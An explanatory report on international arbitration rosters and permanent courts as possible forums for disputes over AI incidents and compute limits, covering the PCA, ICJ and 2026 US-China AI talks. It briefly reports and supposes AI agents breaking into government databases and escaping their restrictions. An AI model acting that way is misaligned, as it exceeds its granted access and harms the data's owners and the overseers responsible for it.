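# Standing international bodies for disputes over AI incidents and compute commitments

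## What would such a body decide, and what exists today?

A standing international body for artificial intelligence (AI) disputes would settle cross-border disagreements about harm from AI systems or about promises of computing power. It could be a permanent court, whose judges are in office before any dispute arises, or a roster of arbitrators from which the two sides form a tribunal when they need one. States have set up both kinds for other subjects since 1899, but nobody has yet set up either for AI.

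Suppose a company in one country runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks online with little supervision, and the agent breaks into another country's government database. That country's government wants compensation and wants to know what the agent copied. It may also want the company's home state to accept responsibility. A similar case arose in 2026, when Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster.

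Suppose two states have promised not to train any AI model above a certain size, and one accuses the other of secretly doing so. The accused state denies it and refuses to open its data centres. This case is still hypothetical because no treaty in force sets such a limit, though several draft treaties propose one.

The break-in is an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or unauthorised access. The quarrel over the oversized model concerns a compute commitment, which is a promise to limit, declare, supply or buy "compute", the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems.

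### Who is on each side

A single break-in can produce several disputes. The injured government may sue or prosecute the company in its own courts, and the owner of a website that the agent damaged on the way may bring a claim against the company under a contract or ordinary liability law. It becomes a dispute between states only when the injured government holds the other government responsible, which requires a further legal argument for why a state should answer for a private company's agent. A tribunal that can hear one of these disputes cannot automatically hear the others. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court in The Hague, hears contentious cases only between states, so OpenAI could not sue or be sued there.

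Disputes over compute divide in a similar way. Only states could promise one another in a treaty to limit training, so disputes over those limits are a matter for states. Promises to supply or buy compute mostly involve companies. If a cloud provider fails to deliver chips that a developer has paid for, their contract will usually name the court or arbitral institution that hears the complaint. A government may also promise electricity and permits to a foreign firm that builds a data centre, then withdraw them. The firm then needs a forum outside that government's own courts, and an investment treaty or a contract may provide one.

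Some disputes over compute don't involve a clear commitment. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A tribunal needs a rule to apply, so China would have to point to an existing obligation, as it tried to do in 2022 when it complained to the World Trade Organization about earlier chip controls.

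### Ways of settling a dispute

Article 33 of the UN Charter lists the peaceful methods states can use to settle disputes. Five matter most here, and they differ in how much control the parties give up.

- In negotiation the parties talk to each other and nobody else takes part.
- In mediation an outsider helps them and may propose terms, which either side can refuse.
- In an inquiry an outsider establishes the facts, and the parties normally remain free to decide what follows from them.
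- In arbitration the parties submit to a binding decision, called an award, by people whom they have chosen or whom they have agreed on a way of choosing.
- In adjudication a court with judges already in office gives the binding decision.

"Binding" means that the losing state has a legal duty to comply. It does not mean that anyone can force it to.

An inquiry could settle much of a dispute over AI, even though the outsider who conducts it need not suggest a solution. In the break-in, the two governments may disagree mainly about whether somebody instructed the agent to enter the database or it did so on its own. In the training case, they may disagree about a single number, the total floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs) used to train the model. If both governments would accept an outsider's answer, they may have little left to argue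 about, but if one would accept only a favourable answer, the other will want a tribunal.

### Why consent comes first

Unlike a domestic court, an international tribunal cannot summon an unwilling defendant if that defendant is a state. Its jurisdiction, meaning its legal power to decide the case, rests on the consent of the states involved. In 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, declined to give the League of Nations an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia because Russia had not agreed to take part.

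States give consent in three main ways. They can make an agreement for a single case after the dispute has arisen, as Malaysia and Singapore did in 2003 when they sent their dispute over the island of Pedra Branca to the ICJ. They can also include a dispute clause in a treaty, which sends later disagreements about that treaty to a named tribunal or procedure. In 2006, Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river under a clause in their 1975 river treaty, written decades before anyone planned the mills. Lastly, a state can make a general declaration that accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance towards any other state that has done the same. Australia's case against Japanese whaling, which the court decided in 2014, rested on two such declarations. More than seventy states, not including the United States or China, have a declaration in force, and many of these declarations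 exclude subjects that the state wants to keep out of court.

Disputes over AI incidents have already begun, but they are likely to be harder to bring before a tribunal by these routes than disputes over compute commitments. A treaty limiting training could include a dispute clause from the start, when neither side knew which of them would later be accused. For a break-in, there may be no such treaty. The injured state would then need an older treaty whose clause happens to fit, general declarations by both states, or the consent of an opponent that has just been caught and has strong reason to refuse.

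A court may also lack the consent it needs when a dispute involves a third country. In the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, Italy asked the ICJ to award it gold that had belonged to Albania's national bank. The court declined to decide because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented. An AI agent may run on servers in one state, belong to a company in another and cause damage in a third. If a claim against one government depends on a finding that an absent government broke the law, the court may be unable to decide it.

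### The two designs

Arbitration and adjudication both end in a binding decision, and both need consent. They differ in what exists before the dispute does.

| | Roster of arbitrators | Permanent court |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the judges? | The parties choose them for the case, directly or through an agreed procedure | States elect them with no particular case in view |
| When are they in office? | From the formation of the tribunal until the end of the case | For a fixed term (nine years at the ICJ), whether or not cases arrive |
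| Who pays? | The parties pay the arbitrators and the costs of the hearing | Member states pay through a common budget; each party pays its own lawyers |
| Do rulings build a body of precedent? | Weakly: tribunals change from case to case, and parties may keep an award secret | More strongly: rulings are public, and the court usually follows its earlier ones |

Precedent carries more weight in a standing court than in arbitration, but the difference is one of degree. Under Article 59 of its Statute, an ICJ judgment binds only the parties and only in that case, so later judges are formally free to depart from it. In practice they seldom do so without giving reasons, and states plan on that basis. That predictability would matter for a compute limit, because every member would want to know how the tribunal counts a training run that a developer has split across several data centres. Two states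 with a single dispute over a break-in might care more about choosing an arbitrator who can read server logs.

### The US-China incident channel

The most prominent arrangement between governments on AI incidents is a proposed channel for messages. On 20 September 2026, at talks in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that Washington and Beijing notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described the idea as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. The most contentious compute issue between the two countries, export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, was excluded, according to US trade representative Jamieson Greer.

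Five days later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington, and their governments then published nearly identical passages on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments would hold a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026". Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or specifies what happens if the governments disagree.

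Those gaps remained in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, who asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

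Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further. Its suggested agenda for the November China-US AI dialogue included which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what should happen when a side fails to report. The last item comes close to dispute settlement. If one government complains of a late warning and the other replies that the event was too minor to report, the complaint remains unresolved unless someone decides who is right.

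China's commerce ministry counts the September talks as the first AI dialogue and places them under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese news outlet UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next session in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece of 24 November, still described the session as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have confirmed since then that the session took place, and no text from it has come to light.

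The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times, Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said that AI must remain under human control. Trump said that at least minimal safeguards would be good. Asked what they might be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent later told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

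The channel cannot decide a dispute. No outsider takes part, and neither side has agreed to accept anyone else's finding of fact. At most, it would support negotiation by letting one government warn the other, or assure it that a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack. In the first hours, that may be more useful than any tribunal. A treaty with a dispute clause does not look near. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and VOA quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

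### The White House Accord and the UN bodies

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord was voluntary. Its main terms are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor can report that a company has ignored its own controls, but it cannot decide a claim by someone the company has harmed. The accord is also legally unenforceable, so it contains no obligation that a tribunal could enforce. No foreign government signed it.

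The United Nations has two AI bodies with worldwide scope, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and limits the panel to non-military matters. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss cooperation. Neither body can hear a complaint or issue a binding decision. The panel's reports might help a tribunal understand how a class of AI systems behaves, but the panel has no mandate to investigate individual incidents.

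Older institutions could take an AI case now if the parties agreed to send one. The ICJ can hear legal disputes between consenting states whatever technology is involved. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which keeps the roster of arbitrators that states created in 1899, can support tribunals in cases involving companies as well as states. In 2024 JAMS, a private American arbitration firm, issued rules for disputes over AI systems that parties can choose to use. But states have no prior agreement to use any of these forums for AI incidents or limits on compute.

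## How does a roster of arbitrators work, and have states used it?

The oldest standing roster of arbitrators belongs to the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague. Its member states keep a list of people willing to arbitrate, and a permanent office helps the parties run a case once they have chosen a tribunal. Despite its name, the PCA has no sitting judges. Twenty-six governments attended the Hague Peace Conference that created the PCA by treaty in 1899, and a second conference revised the arrangement in a 1907 treaty. A state can join through either treaty.

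### The list, the office and the council

Each member state may put up to four people on the list. They must have "known competency in questions of international law" and the highest moral reputation, but they need no technical knowledge. Their government appoints them for renewable six-year terms. They are officially called "Members of the Court", although many of them never hear a case. The members from each state also jointly nominate candidates for election to the ICJ, so a government has a reason to fill its places even if it never intends to arbitrate.

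The office, known as the International Bureau, passes documents between the parties, keeps the archives and provides hearing rooms and staff. An Administrative Council of the member states' diplomats in The Hague, chaired by the Dutch foreign minister, supervises the Bureau. The council controls the budget but has no say in how a tribunal decides a case. Member states share the cost of the Bureau, while the parties to a case pay their own expenses and split the tribunal's costs equally.

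Parties can choose arbitrators who are not on the list. In the English translation in the Centre for International Law's *1899 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (2019), Article 24 requires states that turn to the "Permanent Court" to choose arbitrators from the list. But Article 32 also lets them appoint arbitrators "as they please", and Article 26 allows the Bureau to lend its rooms and staff to any special tribunal. Two states can therefore choose five people who have never been on the list and still have the PCA's staff run the case.

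### A case from agreement to award

Suppose the two governments in the AI break-in agreed to arbitrate under the later treaty, the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (Centre for International Law, 1907). They would first sign a special agreement, or *compromis*, that defines the dispute, sets the time for appointing arbitrators and fixes the order and dates of the written arguments. They could keep it narrow, for example by asking only whether the agent copied any health records and leaving compensation to later talks. If they disagreed about what the agreement covered, the tribunal would interpret it.

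Each government then appoints two arbitrators, only one of whom can be its own national or one of its own nominees to the list. These four choose a fifth, the umpire, who presides. If the four split evenly, the two governments ask a third state to choose. If the governments cannot agree on a third state, each picks a different one, and those two states choose the umpire. If those states have not agreed after two months, each proposes two candidates from the list who have no ties to either party, and they draw lots. The 1899 version had no lottery, so a deadlock over the umpire could have lasted indefinitely.

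Each government first submits written arguments and supporting documents, and must give the other copies of them all. An oral hearing follows, in private unless the tribunal opens it with both governments' consent. The arbitrators can ask for further documents but cannot force a government to produce them. If a government refused to hand over the agent's activity logs, the tribunal could only "take note" of the refusal.

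The arbitrators deliberate in private and decide by majority. They must give reasons for the award, which is read aloud at a public sitting. There is no appeal. A party can ask the same tribunal to revise the award only if the *compromis* reserved that right and a decisive new fact has emerged. Revision could matter if, for example, investigators recovered deleted logs a year later.

An award normally binds only the two parties. But if the case involves interpreting a treaty that other states have joined, those states may intervene, and the interpretation then binds those that do. Under a treaty limiting compute, for example, other members could intervene in a dispute over how to count a training run, and the ruling on that question would bind them too.

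### When a party refuses to appoint

The 1907 lottery solves a deadlock over the umpire, but if one government appoints nobody, neither Hague treaty lets anyone else fill its seats. The 1907 treaty does allow one party to ask the PCA to draw up the *compromis* without the other's cooperation in two cases. The first is when a general arbitration treaty covers the dispute, although the other state can block the request by declaring that the dispute is not one it must arbitrate, unless the treaty leaves that question to the tribunal. The second is when the party claims contract debts owed to its nationals and the other state has already accepted an offer of arbitration. The five commissioners who would draw up the document are also appointed through the ordinary procedure, so a government could block them too by refusing to appoint.

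Modern arbitration rules deal with this by naming an appointing authority, an outsider who picks an arbitrator if a party fails to do so. The most widely used rules come from UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission. They allow the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) to act as the appointing authority or choose someone else for the role. According to the PCA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Secretary-General handled 16 requests to appoint an arbitrator in 2025 and 19 to designate an appointing authority.

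Some treaties allow a case to proceed when a state refuses to appoint arbitrators. When China refused to take part in the South China Sea case, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed an arbitrator on its behalf. India named no arbitrators when Pakistan brought a case over hydroelectric plants under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. The tribunal went ahead with five members instead of seven and rejected India's objections to its jurisdiction in 2023. In 2025 India announced it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". The tribunal ruled that this did not affect its jurisdiction, and in August it issued an award interpreting the treaty.

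In both cases the absent state had consented years earlier by joining the treaty, which no appointing authority could have done for it.

### The bargain of 1899

The Hague treaties have no remedy for an absent party because the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) began as a compromise with governments that did not want to be forced to arbitrate. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the 1899 conference mainly to limit armaments, but the delegates achieved little on that. Arbitration looked more promising, and the PCA's *History* describes a century of successful cases before the conference, culminating in the *Alabama* arbitration between the United States and Britain in 1871–72.

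Russia proposed making arbitration compulsory for a limited range of disputes, such as money claims and disagreements over postal, telegraph and copyright treaties. States could still have refused whenever they thought their vital interests or honour were at stake. Britain's chief delegate, Sir Julian Pauncefote, proposed a permanent tribunal, and the American delegation brought its own plan.

Germany at first opposed both compulsory arbitration and a permanent tribunal. The head of its delegation, Count Münster, privately explained one reason to his American counterpart, Andrew Dickson White, who recorded it in his diary. Münster said Germany could mobilise its army faster than any rival, so a pause for arbitration would only give its enemies time to catch up. Emperor Wilhelm II also disliked outsiders judging a sovereign's actions. At the conference, the German jurist Philipp Zorn argued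 more mildly that governments needed more experience of occasional arbitration before they bound themselves in advance.

In June, Zorn and an American delegate, Frederick Holls, travelled to Berlin to seek new instructions. Germany eventually accepted a standing list on condition that no state would have to use it, and the other delegations gave up the compulsory clause. Article 16 of the 1899 treaty calls arbitration the most effective and equitable way to settle legal disputes that diplomacy has failed to resolve, but does not require states to use it. Article 19 lets states agree to compulsory arbitration later. Under Article 27, when a serious dispute threatens to break out, other members have a duty to remind the states involved that the PCA is available, and those states must treat the reminder as friendly.

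That concession kept Germany in the system, which it later used. In 1908 German consular officials in Casablanca tried to help deserters from the French Foreign Legion escape, and the resulting dispute with France raised fears of war. The two governments sent it to a PCA tribunal, which ruled in 1909. At the 1907 conference, 32 of the 44 delegations had voted for a treaty that would have made arbitration compulsory for some disputes. Germany again led the opposition, and the delegates dropped the proposal because they wanted near-unanimity. A plan for a court with permanent judges also failed that year.

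### Membership and caseload

The PCA had 126 member states at the end of 2025. Indonesia became the 127th in February 2026, and a more recent count gives 129. The United States, China and Russia are all members. This wide membership shows that states accept a voluntary roster, but it is little evidence that they want to use it, since a state can be a member for a century without arbitrating anything.

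The first case at the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) came in 1902, when the United States and Mexico arbitrated a claim over the Pious Fund, money meant for the Catholic Church in California. By the outbreak of war in 1914, PCA tribunals had given about fourteen awards. They gave fewer than ten in the two decades after the war, when states could also go to the new Permanent Court of International Justice. From the mid-1930s to the end of the 1980s there were only a handful of cases. These counts are approximate because historians differ on whether to include inquiries and tribunals that used only the PCA's staff, but the half-century lull is clear on any count.

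Several changes brought the PCA back into use. From 1976, UNCITRAL's rules gave the PCA's Secretary-General a regular role in choosing arbitrators. In the early 1980s the PCA helped set up the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which dealt with thousands of claims left over from the Iranian revolution. In the 1990s governments signed many investment treaties that let foreign companies bring arbitration against a state directly. The PCA's members did not need a new treaty to let it take such cases, because it had handled its first dispute between a company and a state in 1934, when the Radio Corporation of America brought a claim against China.

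The recent growth has come almost entirely from companies and contracts. The yearly figures below are from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Annual Reports* and count every case open at some point in the year. The June 2026 column counts only cases open at that time, so its lower total doesn't necessarily mean demand has fallen.

| Type of case | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
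| Arbitrations between states | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Investors against states | 86 | 126 | 116 | 90 |
| Contracts involving a state or another public body | 51 | 74 | 119 | 101 |
| Other proceedings | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 148 | 211 | 251 | 210 |

The PCA's contract cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, while its arbitrations between states barely changed. Even in 2022, when it had 204 cases, only four were between states. Its caseload is therefore good evidence that governments and companies trust its staff to administer a dispute, but weaker evidence that states would bring it their disputes with each other over AI.

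It is also hard to judge the list's value from the docket. There seems to be no published count of how often parties appoint someone from outside the list, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) names the arbitrators in its inter-state cases without marking which of them are on it. Outside appointments are probably routine, because most of today's cases reach the PCA under rules that don't require the parties to use the list. Some treaties, including the 2020 EU-UK trade agreement, have their own lists of arbitrators. When the European Union used that agreement to challenge Britain's ban on fishing for sandeel, a small fish that seabirds eat, the PCA supplied the staff and the hearing room.

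### Specialist lists for the environment and outer space

A general list of international lawyers may not include anyone who understands how an AI agent escapes its restrictions. The PCA has twice tried to meet a similar need by writing special rules for a technical field and attaching lists of suitable arbitrators and scientific experts.

The PCA adopted the first set of these rules in 2001, for disputes over natural resources and the environment. States, companies and international organisations have since written the rules into treaties and contracts. The PCA's latest account of them does not give the number of cases, and outsiders cannot easily count them because contract arbitrations are often confidential. There may have been few cases, but it would be wrong to assume there have been none.

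In 2025 the PCA administered five inter-state proceedings with an environmental element, including the sandeel case, the two Indus proceedings and a claim by Azerbaijan that Armenia had harmed wildlife. States were clearly willing to put environmental disputes before outsiders, but each case reached the PCA under a treaty with its own clause on disputes, so nobody needed the special rules to bring it.

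The outer-space rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) are a closer model for AI, because they deal with a field full of private companies, technical evidence and military secrets. An advisory group began work in 2009, and the PCA's Administrative Council adopted the *Optional Rules for Arbitration of Disputes Relating to Outer Space Activities* in 2011. The rules needed no new treaty, so the PCA could probably produce AI rules in the same way.

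Wolters Kluwer's *The 10 Year Anniversary of the PCA Outer Space Rules* describes what the drafters added to the ordinary UNCITRAL rules. The Secretary-General keeps a list of arbitrators who know the field and a list of scientific experts, and parties and tribunals may choose from them but don't have to. A tribunal can ask the parties for a plain-language explanation of the technology. If a party fears that disclosing information would cause it serious harm, the tribunal can appoint a confidentiality adviser, who examines the material and answers the tribunal's questions without passing the material to the other side. In an AI case, such an adviser could inspect a company's model or logs without its competitor seeing them.

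Nobody is publicly known to have used these rules, though a confidential case is possible. The Wolters Kluwer article found no reported case near the rules' tenth anniversary, and *Navigating Disputes Beyond Earth* (Farooqui, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) found none five years later.

The list of arbitrators has shrunk as well. According to the article, it had twelve people from eleven countries, including China. By April 2026, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Specialized Panel of Arbitrators* (2026) listed nine people, from Austria, Brazil, the Netherlands, Paraguay, South Korea, Spain and Thailand. None came from the United States, China or Russia, the three countries with the longest records of launching people into orbit.

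### Special arbitration at sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has an expert roster with firmer legal backing. Its Annex VIII provides for "special arbitration" of disputes over fisheries, the marine environment, marine research and navigation. Four international organisations each keep a list of experts in one of these fields, and every member state may nominate two people to each list. The experts need not be lawyers. Each party appoints two members of a five-person tribunal, preferably from the relevant list, and the parties agree on a president. The UN Secretary-General can make any appointment that the parties fail to make.

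The parties can also ask such a tribunal just to establish the facts. Unlike parties to an ordinary inquiry, they must then accept its findings as conclusive unless they agree otherwise. In the AI break-in, a similar procedure could settle whether the agent acted on instructions, and the parties could then negotiate the consequences.

No state appears to have ever started an Annex VIII arbitration. By September 2025, states had brought 15 cases under Annex VII of the same convention, which provides for ordinary arbitration, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration had administered 14 of them, according to its *PCA Publishes Contribution to 2025 Report of United Nations Secretary-General on Oceans* (2025).

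### Why parties have passed over the expert lists

Annex VIII has had no cases, probably because few states have chosen it. It applies only if both states in a dispute have specifically chosen it, while disputes between states that have not chosen the same procedure normally go to Annex VII. A shortage of disputes cannot explain the difference, because the same states belong to both annexes and many of the Annex VII cases concerned fishing, navigation or the marine environment.

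The lack of a treaty that refers to the list also explains much of how space disputes have been handled. The UN space treaties do not mention the PCA's rules, so the parties must agree to them separately, either in a contract or after a dispute has begun. After India cancelled a deal to lease satellite capacity to a company called Devas, foreign investors brought two arbitrations, which the PCA administered. The investors relied on investment treaties from the 1990s that already provided for UNCITRAL arbitration, so both cases used UNCITRAL's 1976 rules instead of the PCA's. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, has an optional protocol on compulsory arbitration. The protocol also depends on states' consent, and no state had used it by 2013.

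A shortage of disputes is a better explanation in space than at sea, at least between governments, which have seldom made formal claims over damage by satellites. Companies do have space disputes, mostly over launches and satellite capacity, but tend to take them to commercial institutions such as the International Chamber of Commerce. The Wolters Kluwer article cites an informal industry survey that suggested many companies did not know enough about the PCA to consider it. An AI roster could have the same problem if developers and cloud providers kept using the arbitration clauses their lawyers already know.

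Some parties may also prefer familiar lawyers to technical specialists. Ukraine and Russia had both chosen Annex VIII for disputes about fisheries, navigation and the marine environment, yet Ukraine brought its 2016 case over the waters around Crimea under Annex VII. Russia objected that parts of the case belonged before an Annex VIII tribunal, but the arbitrators rejected the objection in 2020. Ukraine may have cared more about having a single tribunal for the whole case than about having lawyers, so the example suggests such a preference but doesn't prove it.

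Recent appointments fit the same pattern. The sandeel dispute depended partly on ecological modelling, and Azerbaijan's claim against Armenia concerns wildlife and habitats, but all six arbitrators in the two cases are lawyers, including Bruno Simma, a former ICJ judge. Governments may reasonably want arbitrators who can run a hearing and write an award that withstands criticism, and prefer to leave the science to expert witnesses.

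A treaty can override that preference by requiring technical arbitrators. The Indus Waters Treaty reserves one of the tribunal's seats for an engineer. It also sends certain technical differences to a single "neutral expert", who must be an engineer too. Michel Lino, a French dam specialist, has been the neutral expert since 2022 in the proceedings over India's Kishenganga and Ratle plants.

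## What does a permanent court add, and why is it harder to create?

A permanent court takes the choice of judges away from the two governments in a dispute, so neither can stall a case by refusing to appoint anyone, and neither can pick judges it expects to be sympathetic. But states must first agree on how to fill the court's seats. They could not agree on this in 1907, and in 2019 a disagreement over appointments shut down the appeals court of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

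### The case for a court and its costs

Elihu Root, the US Secretary of State, set out the case for a court in his instructions to the American delegates at the 1907 Hague conference. He believed governments would accept an impartial ruling but feared they would not get one from arbitrators, who often acted like diplomats looking for a settlement. He wanted salaried judges with no other occupation. Other supporters added that an umpire might try to please both governments in the hope of being reappointed.

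A compromise may suit two governments that mainly want to end a dispute. In the AI break-in, a tribunal might award half the compensation claimed without deciding exactly what the company's home state should have done to prevent the harm. That could end the dispute, but other governments would not learn what precautions they must require of their own companies. Judges on a permanent court have more reason to settle that question because they expect to hear the next case.

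A standing court also saves the time it takes to form a tribunal. The ICJ can register a claim on the day a government files it, but the case may then last for years.

A permanent court costs money even when nobody sues. The ICJ cost UN members roughly $30 million a year in the early 2020s. States brought it almost no new cases between mid-1962 and mid-1971, yet its fifteen judges remained in office. An AI court would run the same risk of sitting idle, since nobody knows how many governments would accept its jurisdiction or how often they would use it.

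Judges on a general court may also know little about the technology. ICJ judges must be qualified for the highest judicial posts in their own countries or be recognised experts in international law. During a nine-year term, a judge may hear cases about borders, fishing and genocide before hearing one about software. A court that heard only AI cases could recruit specialists, but they would have fewer cases to hear.

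### The court planned in 1907

The United States, Britain and Germany jointly proposed a Court of Arbitral Justice at the 1907 conference. It would have existed alongside the Permanent Court of Arbitration and drawn many of its judges from that court's roster. Germany had resisted a permanent tribunal in 1899, but this court would have heard only disputes that governments had agreed to send it, by treaty or case by case.

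The delegates worked out most of the details. Under the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention relative to the Creation of a Judicial Arbitration Court*, judges would serve renewable twelve-year terms. They would earn 6,000 Dutch florins a year, plus 100 for each day in session, and could not act as lawyers in international cases. The full court would meet every June. Three judges, elected each year by their colleagues, would handle smaller cases between sessions and could cancel the June session if they thought it unnecessary.

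They left out how many judges there would be and which states would appoint them. The conference had 44 delegations, and a judge from each would have made the court too large to work. The American delegates had suggested fifteen judges. But the great powers wanted permanent representation, and the smaller states did not want an inferior position. One proposal gave each of the eight great powers a judge at all times and let the other states take turns.

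Ruy Barbosa, the head of Brazil's delegation, objected that permanent seats for the great powers would violate the equality of states. According to Obregón, his stand won him acclaim across Latin America. Janssen, who studied the diplomatic correspondence, argues that Brazil was pursuing status more than principle, and that the dispute helped it lead a Latin American coalition. Both accounts can be true, and in both, a seat on the court mattered to governments for reasons that had little to do with deciding cases well.

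Joseph Choate, one of the American delegates, offered ten ways of choosing the judges, and none won general support. The conference approved the draft anyway and recommended that states open the court once they had agreed on its judges, but they never agreed, so the court never opened.

An AI court could provoke a similar argument. The United States and China have most of the leading AI developers and might expect permanent seats. Countries that mainly use those developers' systems could reply that they are just as likely to be harmed.

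### A court that its members abandoned

Five Central American states avoided the problem of 1907 because they were few enough to each have a judge. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua created the Central American Court of Justice by treaty that December, and it opened in 1908. Its jurisdiction was unusually wide. Member states had to accept its rulings on any dispute between them that diplomacy had failed to settle, and individuals could sue the government of another member state, though the five who tried all lost.

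The court's most important cases concerned a 1914 treaty between Nicaragua and the United States. Nicaragua received three million dollars for granting the Americans the right to build a canal across its territory and a naval base on the Gulf of Fonseca, which Nicaragua shares with El Salvador and Honduras. Costa Rica complained that a canal would affect its rights on the San Juan River, and El Salvador complained that the base would violate its rights in the gulf.

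The judges ruled against Nicaragua in 1916 and 1917. They would not declare the treaty void, because the United States was not a member of the court and had not consented to its jurisdiction. Nicaragua rejected both rulings, and the United States kept its treaty. Nicaragua then gave notice that it was leaving, and the court closed in March 1918 when its founding treaty expired after ten years.

A tribunal of arbitrators would probably have done no better, since it also would have had no authority over the United States and no way to force Nicaragua to comply. But an arbitral tribunal dissolves after its award anyway, whereas when the Central American court closed, its member states lost their forum for every other dispute.

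### How the League filled the seats

The founders of the League of Nations revived the idea of a world court after the First World War. In 1920 the League's Council asked a committee of jurists, including Root, to draft a statute. The League's secretariat collected plans for the committee, including the Central American convention, but giving every member state a judge was no more practical than it had been in 1907.

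The drafters of the League of Nations' court had two bodies elect the judges separately. The great powers had permanent seats on the League's Council, while every member state had a vote in its Assembly. A candidate needed a majority in both, so neither group could fill the court without the other. No country had a legal right to a seat, but the electors had to make sure the bench represented the world's main legal systems. The International Court of Justice's *Handbook* (2019) calls this solution simple in hindsight but "a considerable achievement" at the time.

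The Council and Assembly elected the first eleven judges and four deputies of the Permanent Court of International Justice in September 1921, and the court opened in The Hague the following February. Between 1922 and 1940 it dealt with 29 contentious cases (disputes between states) and gave 27 advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions asked by an international body. In 1933 it ruled that Denmark, not Norway, owned eastern Greenland, and Norway accepted the decision.

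The court's business declined during the 1930s as relations among the major powers worsened. In 1931 it advised, by eight votes to seven, that a planned customs union between Germany and Austria would breach Austria's promises to protect its own independence. The narrow vote led critics to accuse the judges of following their governments' politics. Germany left the League in 1933 and withdrew from two pending cases. The court held its last session in February 1940, three months before Germany invaded the Netherlands, and the League dissolved it in 1946.

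The rules and election method of the Permanent Court of International Justice changed little during its decline in the 1930s. States kept both when they created its successor, the International Court of Justice, which suggests that they blamed the decline more on the politics of the period than on the court's design.

### Who sits on the International Court of Justice

The ICJ has fifteen judges, each from a different country. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect five of them every three years, voting separately, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both. The Security Council's permanent members cannot use their vetoes in these elections.

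The elections can still be difficult. In 2017 the British judge Christopher Greenwood had majority support in the Security Council, while the Indian judge Dalveer Bhandari had it in the General Assembly. After repeated rounds of voting, Britain withdrew its candidate and was left without a judge for the first time in the court's history. Russia's candidate lost in 2023. Neither defeat stopped the court from working, because no state can keep a seat empty by objecting to the winner.

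Each party can also have its own judge on the bench. A sitting judge from one of the countries in a case normally stays on, and a government without one may appoint a "judge ad hoc", who has a full vote in that case. When Australia sued Japan over whaling, the bench already included a Japanese judge, Hisashi Owada, so Australia appointed the Australian lawyer Hilary Charlesworth. Each judge sided with their own country on the main question, which Australia won by twelve votes to four. A party's own judge can make sure that colleagues understand its argument, but can rarely decide the result.

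States that want more influence can ask for a special chamber, a smaller group of the court's judges that hears one case. Both governments must approve the number of judges, and the court's president asks for their views on who should sit. Canada and the United States requested the first such chamber in 1981 for their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine. They had agreed to take the case to arbitration if the court did not give them the chamber they wanted. The court granted their request, although some judges objected that this gave the parties too much control. It formed six such chambers between 1982 and 2002.

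Two governments with an AI dispute could therefore use the ICJ much as they would use arbitration, if they were willing to choose from its existing judges.

### The unused environmental chamber

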